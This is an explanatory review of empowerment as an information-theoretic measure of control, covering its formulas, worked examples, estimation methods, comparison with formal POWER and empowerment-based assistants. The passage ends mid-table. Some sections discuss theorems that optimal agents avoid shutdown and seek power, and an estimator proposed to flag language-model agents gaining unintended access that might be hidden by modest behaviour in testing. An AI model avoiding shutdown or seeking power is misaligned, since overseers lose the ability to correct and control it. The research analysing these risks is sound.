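# Empowerment as a measure of control, and its use in research on power-seeking and AI assistance

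## What does empowerment measure, and how is it calculated?

Empowerment, in its technical sense, measures in bits how much an agent could influence what it will later sense. The agent can be an animal, a robot, a simulated creature or a person. The definition needs only a set of actions, a sensor, and the probability that each action leads to each sensor reading. An agent whose actions make no difference to its later readings has zero bits of empowerment. An agent that can reliably choose between two distinguishable futures has one bit, and each doubling of the number of futures it can choose between adds another. In everyday speech, to empower people is to give them rights, means or confidence, but the formula includes none of these.

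Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005 in the field of artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots. Researchers in robotics and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, later adopted it as a way to get sensible behaviour from machines that have no assigned task. Many AI safety researchers worry that capable AI systems will seek power, and a formula for influence may help make that worry precise. Some have also proposed machines that increase a human's empowerment instead of their own.

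### One utility for any body

A designer who wants an artificial creature to behave well normally writes a utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv object that someone has to write a new function for each creature and each task. Living things partly solve this problem through homeostasis. Citing the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, the three describe how an organism holds "essential variables" such as body temperature and sugar level steady. The mechanism is general, but evolution had to find a different list of variables for each lineage. They wanted a utility function that needed no such list, that an agent could compute from its immediate surroundings, and that would apply unchanged to any body.

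*Empowerment*, the other paper Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wrote that year, supports this idea with examples of things that are useful for many different ends, such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Players of the board game Othello made a similar discovery when they began to count mobility, the number of moves open to them. This led to the slogan "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

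The idea also draws on the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals perceive places in terms of affordances, meaning what the animal can perceive and do there. Klyubin and colleagues count two results as different only if the agent's own sensor registers a difference. Turning a page with the left hand or the right is the same act if the sensor registers only the page, but two different acts if it also registers the hands. Gibson rejected information theory as an account of perception, on the grounds that the environment does not send messages to anybody. Klyubin and colleagues still used the theory, following Ashby, who had applied it to control without assuming a sender with intentions.

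### From actions to bits

In the perception-action loop, an agent reads its sensor, acts, changes the world and reads its sensor again. Empowerment treats one stretch of this loop, from a series of actions to a later sensor reading, as a communication channel of the kind Claude Shannon analysed. The actions are the channel's input, the reading is its output, and the world in between can add noise.

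Mutual information is the number of bits that one random variable tells us, on average, about another. For an action sequence A and a later reading S it is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

The term p(s|a), the probability of reading s after sequence a, is a fact about the world and the body. The term p(a), how often the agent picks each sequence, is a fact about its habits. Channel capacity gets rid of the habits: it is the largest mutual information that any choice of p(a) can give. (A later variant, effective empowerment, keeps the behaviour a person actually shows.) The n-step empowerment of a state s is then

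E(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₜ₊ₙ | s)

where n is the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which the influence counts.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the first years of research, stress that the maximising distribution is used only to score a state, not to choose what the agent does. An empowerment-seeking agent scores each state its next action might lead to, takes the action with the highest expected score, and then repeats the process. It never has to carry out the action sequences used to calculate the scores.

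### Three cases worked by hand

In a simple example, an agent on a grid can step in four directions or stay put, and a sensor reports its position. Two steps give 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences, but sequences that end in the same cell count as one. From open ground, they end in 13 different cells (the starting cell, 4 neighbours and 8 cells beyond), so two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. From a corner, they end in only 6 cells, which gives log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, so an agent that seeks empowerment leaves the corner.

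Noise lowers empowerment even when every outcome remains reachable. Suppose there are two actions, each of which produces its own outcome 90% of the time and the other action's outcome 10% of the time. By symmetry, the best input distribution gives the two actions equal probability, so the outcome has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the action reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, and the empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits. Counting the reachable outcomes would give one bit.

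The third case shows why the definition takes a maximum. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks uniformly, the mutual information is only 0.056 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), as though the agent had almost no choice. Maximizing it puts half the probability on the odd action and gives the capacity, 0.69 nats, or one bit, which corresponds to two real options. The gap can widen as the agent plans more steps ahead. In another example from the paper, all but one of the 32 possible five-step sequences lead into a trap with no exit. The effective number of outcomes is 1.14 under uniform choice but 2 when calculated from capacity, because the agent can still avoid the trap.

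### What the sensor and the horizon decide

The original experiments used grids like the one above. In an empty grid with a horizon of five steps, Klyubin and colleagues found that the agent could reach 61 cells from any starting point, so empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits because it blocked some cells. A box that the agent could push raised it nearby to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable combinations of agent position and box position. When they removed the box's position from the sensor, empowerment was again 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box.

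Empowerment leaves out any effect on the world that the chosen sensor does not register, however large. Someone has to choose the sensor, so the "universal" utility still depends on a design decision.

Empowerment also depends on the horizon. In a 10 × 10 maze, one-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits in the open, and reflected only whether there was a wall next to the agent. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze scored high. Nobody has worked out in general when a local calculation like this will reflect an environment's global structure. If the horizon is long enough that every cell can be reached from every other, each cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to go anywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An overly detailed sensor has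 the same effect, because if it records every past action, all action sequences become distinguishable and all states score the same.

Since an agent's body affects its empowerment, bodies can also be evolved for high empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues put a signal source on an infinite grid and gave the agent a sensor with up to 20 sampling points, which reported only the point with the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm then selected sensor layouts for four-step empowerment, in at least ten runs of 1,000 generations for each starting place. When the agent started at the source, the best sensors tracked its displacement and reached 4.32 bits, the maximum for a sensor with 20 states. When it started 20 cells across and 20 up from the source, the best sensor reported only a rough bearing and reached 2.81 bits. In a second experiment, they fixed a 16-state sensor and evolved the set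 of actions instead. Near the source, four actions were enough to reach the maximum of 4 bits. Far away, the algorithm reduced the set to two or three actions, again with 2.81 bits. Many different action sets tied for the highest score, while most of the best sensor layouts were nearly the same across runs.

These small demonstrations show that the measure works as a breeding target and that the results suit the agent's environment. Salge and colleagues concede that the research is not yet a conclusive argument for the larger hypothesis that natural evolution produces organisms that behave as if they maximised empowerment.

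### Methods of calculation, and where each breaks

In a discrete world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable end states. One can calculate it by running each action sequence in a model and counting the different end states that result. This method fails when outcomes are uncertain, as the example with swapped actions showed.

**The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.** This is the standard method for a noisy discrete channel. It goes as follows:

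1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Compute p(s), the overall distribution of outcomes that these probabilities produce.
3. For each sequence, compute d(a) = Σ p(s|a) ln [ p(s|a) / p(s) ], which measures how far its outcomes depart from the overall distribution.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by exp(d(a)) and rescale so that the total is one.
5. Recompute p(s) and d(a). The sum of p(a) d(a) is the current estimate, in nats. Repeat from step 4 until it stops changing.

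In the example with 100 actions, this procedure takes one round. Each of the 99 duplicates has d = ln(1/0.99), about 0.01, and the remaining action has d = ln 100, about 4.6. After step 4, the duplicates have the same total weight as the remaining action, and the estimate is 0.69 nats.

The number of action sequences can make the method impractical. Five actions over ten steps make almost 9.8 million sequences. In the version that Jung and colleagues built for continuous states, which replaces an integral over outcomes with random samples, the amount of computation grows with the square of that number. In a continuous world without noise, practically every sequence gives a slightly different sensor reading, so every state gets the same maximum score. The modeller has to add noise, and the amount affects the result. Dividing continuous values into bins also creates artefacts. Salge and colleagues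 give the example of an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line. If its position is rounded to whole numbers, it appears more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0, purely because 1.5 is a rounding boundary.

**Sparse sampling** runs only some of the action sequences. In a noiseless world, counting the distinct end states in a sample gives an estimate that can be too low but not too high. Some builders of assistive machines use an even cruder proxy, the spread of those end states. A more selective method, which Anthony and colleagues proposed in 2011 as "impoverished empowerment", computes empowerment in full over a short horizon, keeps the few sequences that contribute most, and extends only those. It cannot recover a sequence dropped early, even if extending that sequence would have led to many more states.

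**The linear Gaussian channel.** For small pushes, a pendulum or a robot arm responds roughly in proportion, so that the reading equals a matrix T times the actions, plus noise. With Gaussian noise of variance one and a cap P on the average power of the actions, the capacity has an exact solution. A singular value decomposition splits T into independent channels with gains σᵢ, and

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ), subject to Σ Pᵢ ≤ P

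The review by Salge and colleagues mistakenly omits the square on the gains. A procedure called water-filling finds the best split of power. It gives power to the strongest channel until a little more would help just as much in the next strongest, and then the two share any additional power.

This is fast, but the cap P can change which state scores higher. Suppose one state has gains of 2 and 1, and another has gains of 1.5 and 1.5. With P = 0.5, the first state scores 0.79 bits and the second 0.64. With P = 3, the first scores 2.09 and the second 2.13. Salge and colleagues report this kind of reversal in a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, the empowerment-seeking controller swings the pendulum up and balances it. With a strong motor, it may leave the pendulum hanging, since it can reach everything from there. The linear approximation also poorly captures options that appear abruptly,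 such as moving a box, which the agent can do only once it touches the box.

**The variational bound.** Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende brought empowerment to neural networks in 2015. Their approach rests on an inequality: for any function q that guesses the actions from the outcome,

I(A; S | s₀) ≥ average of [ log q(a | s, s₀) − log p(a | s₀) ]

with equality when q is the true posterior probability. One trains a network to play the part of q and raises the right-hand side, with no need to list sequences. The weakness is that a poor guesser understates the agent's influence, and from the number alone one can't tell a powerless agent from a badly trained network.

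The same bound can be used to learn skills if a label for a whole behaviour replaces the action sequence. The program picks a label at random, acts, and earns reward if a network can identify the label from the resulting states. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, trace a family of such skill-discovery methods, including VIC, DIAYN and DADS. They also cite a finding by Eysenbach and colleagues that the learned skills may not cover all possible behaviours, and that the main benefit may be a good starting point for later learning.

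### Fixed scripts and agents that react

In their usual form, all of these calculations are open-loop. They score a state by action sequences fixed in advance, which the agent cannot adjust in response to what happens along the way. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, illustrate the problem with a "Windy Bridge", a narrow path between deadly cells that leads to open ground. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell, so most fixed sequences end in a deadly cell. Open-loop empowerment therefore dips in the middle of the bridge, and an agent that moves towards higher empowerment stays on the more confined side instead of crossing.

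Their closed-loop form, process empowerment, maximises over policies that can respond to each reading along the way. On the same bridge, its score rises steadily towards the open side. Without noise, the two forms give identical values, and both steered an agent around a horseshoe-shaped trap in a hallway. When each step had a 20% chance of a random displacement, only process empowerment still steered the agent around it.

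Process empowerment is the mutual information between the final reading and everything before it, I(Sₜ₊₁; S₁…Sₜ, A₀…Aₜ | s₀), including the intermediate readings as well as the actions. Suppose an agent watches a coin land and stay where it fell but cannot touch it. The early reading predicts the late one perfectly, so process empowerment is one bit even though the agent controls nothing. Part of the measure's advantage in noisy worlds may therefore come from predictability rather than control, which matters a good deal if it is used as an index of someone's power. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that a purer version would leave out the intermediate readings, but they do not yet have a comparable algorithm for it.

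### Empowerment as a drive for learning machines

In reinforcement learning, empowerment mostly serves as an intrinsic motivation, computed from the agent's own situation without a task reward. The classic success is balancing a pole. Empowerment is highest when the pole is upright, because small pushes there lead to the most varied futures. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) makes this link explicit by relating empowerment to the sensitivity of a system's dynamics, and describes a controller that balances inverted pendulums without any external reward. In this case, the engineer also wants the pole upright. Salge and colleagues point out that when the desired state offers few options, an empowerment-seeking agent will not go there.

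Recent results on pre-training agents with empowerment are mixed. Schneider and colleagues trained agents first to seek empowerment in a gridworld and then to reach particular goals. Empowerment over 32 steps was nearly the same in every state, so they used a discounted sum over many horizons. They did 835 fine-tuning runs, one for every possible goal, with each of two simple algorithms, REINFORCE and a basic actor-critic method. With both, the pre-trained agents learned faster than agents trained from scratch. With PPO, a more advanced algorithm, pre-training gave no clear gain. They suspect that PPO already supplies the stability that pre-training would add, and they expect larger benefits in harder environments. This is possible, but they have not tested it, and computing exact empowerment values for every state is feasible only in small environments.

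In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extended the linear Gaussian method to several agents. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise in its own channel, and the calculation repeats water-filling for one agent after another until none can gain by changing its input. They tested the method on a simulated flock of 125 agents whose built-in rule is to align with their neighbours. Under that rule alone, the flock soon shared a single heading, with an order parameter near 1. When each agent sought its own empowerment, with a sensor that registered only its own heading, the order parameter stayed near 0 and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

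They also joined two pendulums at the tips with an elastic tendon. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could reach the upright position together, though each generally had less empowerment there than a pendulum that dominated its partner. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to rise and stay upright, restraining the weaker one through the tendon.

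## How does empowerment compare with other accounts of power and open options?

Empowerment does not depend on what an agent wants. Under another definition, an agent has power if it could achieve many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned that idea into a formula in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and proved theorems about when agents with different goals would head for the same kind of position.

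### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Their agent lives in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function R gives every state a number, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward keeps for each step of delay. V*_R(s) is the most discounted reward that any policy could collect from state s. Then

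POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

where the expectation runs over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two outcomes that last forever gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With n such outcomes, POWER is n/(n + 1), so it stays below 1. Empowerment has no upper limit, and going from 10 outcomes to 20 increases it by one bit but raises POWER only from 0.91 to 0.95.

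Noise can make the two measures rank states differently. State A offers two lasting outcomes, and the agent gets whichever it picks. State B offers four actions, each with its own lasting outcome. An action reaches its own outcome with probability 0.7 and each of the other three outcomes with probability 0.1.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.64 bits |
| POWER, rewards uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.68 |
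| POWER, each reward 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Without noise, B would have 2 bits of empowerment. Noise leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the outcome even when the action is known, which reduces empowerment to 0.64 bits. For POWER, the agent aims at the best of the four outcomes, worth 0.8 on average, and the other three average 1.2 in total, so B's POWER is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.68. Noise therefore removes 68% of B's empowerment, but only 40% of the amount by which its POWER exceeds that of a dead end. Empowerment falls more because it measures how well the outcome identifies the action, while POWER includes the value of unintended outcomes, which are usually worth something.

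The last row of the table shows that POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. When nearly all outcomes are good, choice mainly helps to avoid the rare bad one, so A's reliability is worth more than B's variety. Anyone who uses POWER to measure a person's position must therefore decide which goals count and how much. Empowerment doesn't require that decision, but it does require choosing a sensor and a horizon.

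Turner and colleagues object in particular to empowerment's dependence on the horizon. If an agent starts at a hub, steps into one of two rooms and must then return to the hub, its empowerment is 1 bit for every odd horizon and zero for every even one, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. They also compare two environments with equal numbers of reachable states at every horizon. In one, the agent's first choice determines both its next state and its final state; in the other, it can choose the two separately. Empowerment is the same in both, although the second gives the agent more control. They concede that a version based on whole trajectories could fix this.

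### The symmetry argument and its limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Turner and colleagues proved part of this thesis. In the simplest case, an agent faces a fork where the left path leads to one lasting outcome, x, and the right path leads to two, y and z. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of x and y makes right better. This swap pairs each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right, so those favouring left can never be a majority. Three different rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways, and right is the better choice in four of them.

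The argument starts with any reward function and covers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, so it doesn't require rewards to be uniform. "Most" means at least half of those shuffles. The same reasoning applies whenever the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another.

Requiring an exact copy is demanding, but for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, it is enough to compare the sets of situations in which the agent could remain. Under this version, a shutdown state with no exit is one lasting outcome among many, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while other moves keep thousands of lasting situations within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many that are nothing like the game's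 own score.

The theorems describe optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully, but trained AI systems are rarely optimal. Designers also try to write good reward functions rather than picking them by shuffling, although Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find one that creates no bad incentive to seek power. They state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. They conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

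Even within the theory, the optimal action does not always lead to more POWER. In one example, one action leads to a state with access to three lasting outcomes (POWER 3/4), while the other leads to a state with access to only two of them (POWER 2/3). The second action is nevertheless optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the more powerful state would usually be a detour. Turner repeated this warning in a later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which rejects the intuition that optimal policies seek power by definition. The theorems do support the narrower claim that when an irreversible choice separates a larger set of futures from a smaller one of the same kind, choosing the larger set is optimal for most goals.

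POWER also overstates how much power a lottery player has. Some policy picks the winning ticket, so an optimal agent can win, but nobody would say that an ordinary player has the power to. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Channel capacity has the same flaw as the original measure, because its maximum is taken over every action sequence, including ones the agent would never find.

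### Measuring language-model agents

Effective empowerment avoids the lottery problem by using an agent's actual behaviour. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies it to language models that play text games, browse websites and call software tools. The paper measures the mutual information between an action and the state a random number of steps later, with shorter delays more likely, and averages it over the states the agent visits.

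Effective empowerment is hard to estimate by counting states in text, because different words can describe the same state, as in "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". EELMA first turns each text into a vector, so that similar descriptions lie close together. It then trains networks to distinguish the future that followed a situation from futures taken from other runs. The networks score each future twice, once using the situation and the action and once using the situation alone. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action changed the odds of that future, and the average difference is the estimate of effective empowerment.

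In small grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where exact calculation is possible, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. The results are less clear when the wording varies. The main text gives a typical error of 0.127 bits for reworded Tower of Hanoi states, but an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits against a true value of 0.295 bits. These figures are inconsistent if they cover the same states.

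Effective empowerment generally rose with performance. It fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi when the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step. They also compared four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four domains. The shopping domain showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficulty there lay in reasoning about prices. Across all the WebArena data, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than for simple measures of how varied the behaviour was.

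The exceptions show how control can differ from competence. Qwen did poorly at its tasks on the simulated Reddit site, but its estimated empowerment was fairly high because about 40% of its runs went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. In a customer-service test where hardly any model succeeded, the smaller models had higher estimated empowerment because they generated invalid commands and received varied error messages.

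Song and colleagues also tested whether the estimate could reveal when an agent gains more access than its designers intended. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. True mutual information is never negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The difference between valid and invalid entries was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames.

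This is a promising way to flag important moments without listing them in advance. It is weak evidence of power-seeking, because the task required the login and the prompt told the agent where to find the credentials. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent seeks power, and they propose the estimate as a preliminary screen.

The formula also gives a score of zero in any state where an agent always takes the same action, because the action then carries no information. An agent that took a password at every opportunity could therefore score lower at that step than one that sometimes failed to take it. If an agent behaved modestly during testing, the score would not show what it could do, so a monitor would also need some estimate of its capacity.

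### Many possible futures without control

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a physical account of keeping options open. They imagine a force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures. For a starting state x₀ and a time horizon τ, they define the causal path entropy and the force as

S(x₀, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | x₀) ln Pr(path | x₀)

F = T ∇S

The integral runs over all paths of duration τ, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T sets the strength of the force. The formula has no term for actions.

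In simulation, the force pushed a particle to the middle of its box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. In a third simulation, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, freeing another disc inside. In the last, two discs in separate compartments pulled both ends of a string together and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer compared these results with tool use and cooperation in animals, and suggested a potentially universal model of adaptive behaviour. However, they had set the masses, drag and starting positions so that the string puzzle needed coordinated pulling.

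Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the theory does not explain these results. If the future depends only on the present state, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropy added at each step. With Gaussian noise, that amount depends only on the spread of the noise. If the spread is the same everywhere, every starting state has the same path entropy and the force is zero. In continuous time the entropy diverges, and the natural replacement requires a reference process that Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify.

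Kappen allows for two exceptions. Walls that absorb paths could create a force, but the published examples use walls that the particles bounce off. Hidden variables could also create a force in the tool and cooperation examples, though not in the simpler ones. However, Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation assigns zero probability to paths outside the allowed region, so the boundaries may matter more than the general theory suggests.

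Even if the force exists, having many possible futures is different from controlling which one happens. If eight outcomes are equally likely and no action affects them, path entropy is 3 bits and empowerment is zero. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives the example of slippery ice, where empowerment is low because the agent can't control where it ends up. The two measures are closest when the only randomness is in the agent's choice of actions. Path entropy then equals the mutual information between actions and paths under that behaviour, which may be why both approaches lead agents to balance poles.

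### Knowledge and control

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, explains perception and action by a single principle. In its usual form, an agent chooses the policy π with the lowest expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[ ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π) ] − E[ ln p(o) ]

Here q denotes the agent's beliefs, s the hidden state of the world, and o what the agent will observe. The first term rewards policies that would teach the agent something about the world. The second rewards observations the agent prefers, with those preferences encoded in p(o). For this reason, *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) describes free energy minimisation as a mixture of intrinsic and extrinsic utility.

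Suppose an agent has a sealed letter containing one of eight equally likely messages. Opening it would give the agent 3 bits of knowledge, but the agent has only 1 bit of empowerment, because it can choose whether to open the letter but not what the letter says. If the agent minimises expected free energy and has no preference among the messages, it will open the letter. If it seeks only empowerment and nothing else depends on the contents, it will keep the letter sealed, since opening it uses up the only available choice. If the message were the combination to a safe, reading it would also give the agent control over the safe.

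*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl et al., 2018) reformulates active inference in the perception-action loop and shows how intrinsic motivations other than expected free energy can use the same methods of inference and action selection. The success of an active-inference agent is therefore not in itself evidence that expected free energy is the right motivation.

### Do people seek empowerment?

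The largest study of the question uses *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players combine elements such as fire and earth to make new ones. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players and almost 4.7 million attempted combinations. The game has 720 elements and no external rewards. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. People found more elements than a simulated player that chose at random.

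Brändle and colleagues call an element empowering if it leads to many others. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. This measure counts follow-up products, whereas channel capacity is calculated from the probabilities of actions and outcomes and expressed in bits. To approximate what players might expect, the researchers trained neural networks on word meanings and parts of the game's real structure, then compared each chosen combination with a random alternative.

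Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.38 in predicting players' choices, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had rarely used. Empowerment's coefficient barely changed, to 0.40, when the model included recency, the tendency to reuse recent elements. Recency had a much larger coefficient of 1.76, partly because the game's interface leaves elements from failed attempts in the play area.

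A simpler explanation is that players just want their combinations to work. The researchers calculated empowerment from the game's true structure and compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. The coefficient for empowerment was then 0.08, which was still statistically significant but suggests that much of the original effect came from predicting success.

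In a follow-up, 97 people played a smaller version of the game and 98 played the same version with scrambled pictures and meaningless names. The empowerment coefficient was 0.30 in the first group and −0.05 in the second. People evidently need to know what the elements are before they can guess what those elements might lead to. Both groups received rewards for new elements, so this comparison does not isolate intrinsic motivation.

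In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) use a measure closer to the technical one. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools, for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. For comparison, they trained 13 agents on each of three rewards, which were for varied states, novelty and the game's achievements. They calculated one-step channel capacity from the transitions each player experienced and added it up over all states.

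Adults explored further than the agents with intrinsic rewards. In both adults and children, achievement scores rose with empowerment and with entropy, the variety of states visited. Information gain, a measure of how much a player tried unfamiliar actions, was linked to achievement in adults but not to overall achievement in children. The 2025 preprint by Lidayan and colleagues had reported no significant link between information gain and achievement in either group.

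These correlations do not show that players were seeking empowerment. The total grows as a player reaches more states and learns what more actions do, and an achievement often puts a new item in the inventory, which creates a new state, so successful players would tend to score high whatever their motives. The researchers did not fit a model of individual choices or train an agent to seek empowerment, because the computation was too demanding. Together, the two studies make it plausible that people value things that open up further possibilities, but neither tests whether people choose their actions based on channel capacity.

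## How have researchers built machines that raise someone else's empowerment?

An agent that seeks its own empowerment scores each possible situation by what it could do from there. A machine meant to help a person can instead score each situation by what the person could do. It then needs a model of the person's actions and sensors, but no knowledge of what the person wants. Researchers have tried this in games, simulated robots and a coding assistant. Most replaced channel capacity with a quantity that is easier to compute, so an assistant's success is not always evidence that empowerment itself works.

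### Whose influence over whom?

Designers usually script the companions in video games, and the scripts break down when the game changes. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, proposed a rule meant to work in any game. The companion picks the action with the highest value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

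Transfer empowerment is the channel capacity from the companion's actions to the player's later sensor readings. The companion uses expected values for all three terms because it can't know what the player will do next, and it calculates each term two moves ahead. The researchers found the weights by experimenting.

The researchers tested the rule in a small dungeon game where characters can move, shoot or wait. A dead player has no empowerment, so the companion shot enemies that threatened the player, even when it was in no danger itself. It also kept out of the player's way. If it had maximized only its own empowerment, it would have stayed in the middle of a room, since a corridor offers few moves. The transfer term made it follow the player into the corridor, because from far away it could not affect anything the player sensed. When enemies threatened both of them, it escaped first and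 let the player take a hit, then killed the player's attacker. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself instead.

The plain formula also caused two problems in the companion's behavior. Characters in many games fight as well with one health point as with ten, so a companion looking two moves ahead ignored the player's wounds until death was close. The researchers made wounded characters' actions more likely to fail, so empowerment fell with health. The companion also treated every player action as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it tended to flee from the player. A "trust" rule fixed this by leaving actions that would kill the companion out of its forecast of the player's behavior. Even a helper that ignores a person's goals therefore needs some idea of how that person will behave.

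This evidence is qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues built a few scenarios without human players and described what happened. A follow-up, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), instead created opponents that raise their own empowerment and lower the player's. It also states the assumption behind both designs, that progress in a game usually brings more options and influence.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied similar terms to robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect humans from harm, obey them, and preserve itself, in that order. Salge and Polani propose replacing the first law with human empowerment, the second with transfer empowerment from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, and the third with the robot's own empowerment.

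A robot can raise a person's empowerment without understanding language. Lawyers still argue about what counts as "harm", and it is hard to connect the word to a robot's sensors. Calculating empowerment requires only a model of how actions change sensor readings, in which death or injury appears as a loss of influence. In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, but the robot's position makes a difference only when the person is close enough to walk through.

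The transfer term measures the person's influence over the robot, the reverse of the one in the dungeon game, for two reasons. A robot can make its own reactions more reliable but can't do the same for a person's. Control over a shared object is also limited, so rewarding the robot's influence over the person could encourage it to take control away from them. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, which gives high transfer empowerment. People could learn to use such reactions as simple commands. However, the researchers programmed the copying, so the robot did not learn to obey.

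Salge and Polani do not claim to offer a complete ethics for robots, and they admit several difficulties. The robot must recognise people and know what they can do and sense. If it models only a person's position, it will protect only their mobility. Long horizons take a lot of computation, so the robot might stop a bullet but fail to recognise the value of a restriction that brings benefits years later, such as an environmental law. The usual open-loop calculation also leaves out reactions within the horizon, although the measure that stands in for obedience depends on those reactions.

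The three terms also have to be weighed against each other. If human empowerment were strictly ranked first, it would override the other two, because some tiny gain in it is nearly always available. A weighted sum avoids this but needs arbitrary weights. Salge and Polani conjecture that maximizing human empowerment over a long enough horizon would produce the other two, since a robot has to stay intact and responsive to be useful later. That is plausible, but it would make the problem of computing empowerment over long horizons even more pressing.

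### Help without knowing the goal

Assistive machines more often rely on goal inference. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", point out that this can fail if people act in ways the model doesn't expect or if their real goal is not among the candidates. Their assistant learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the estimated empowerment of the person, and c sets how much it counts.

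In their first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks and see where the person was, but it did not know the person's goal. It estimated empowerment by sparse sampling, with 1,000 simulated trajectories. The table gives the results of 100 trials in which the person started in the centre with a block on each side.

| Method | Success | Mean steps in successful trials |
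|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
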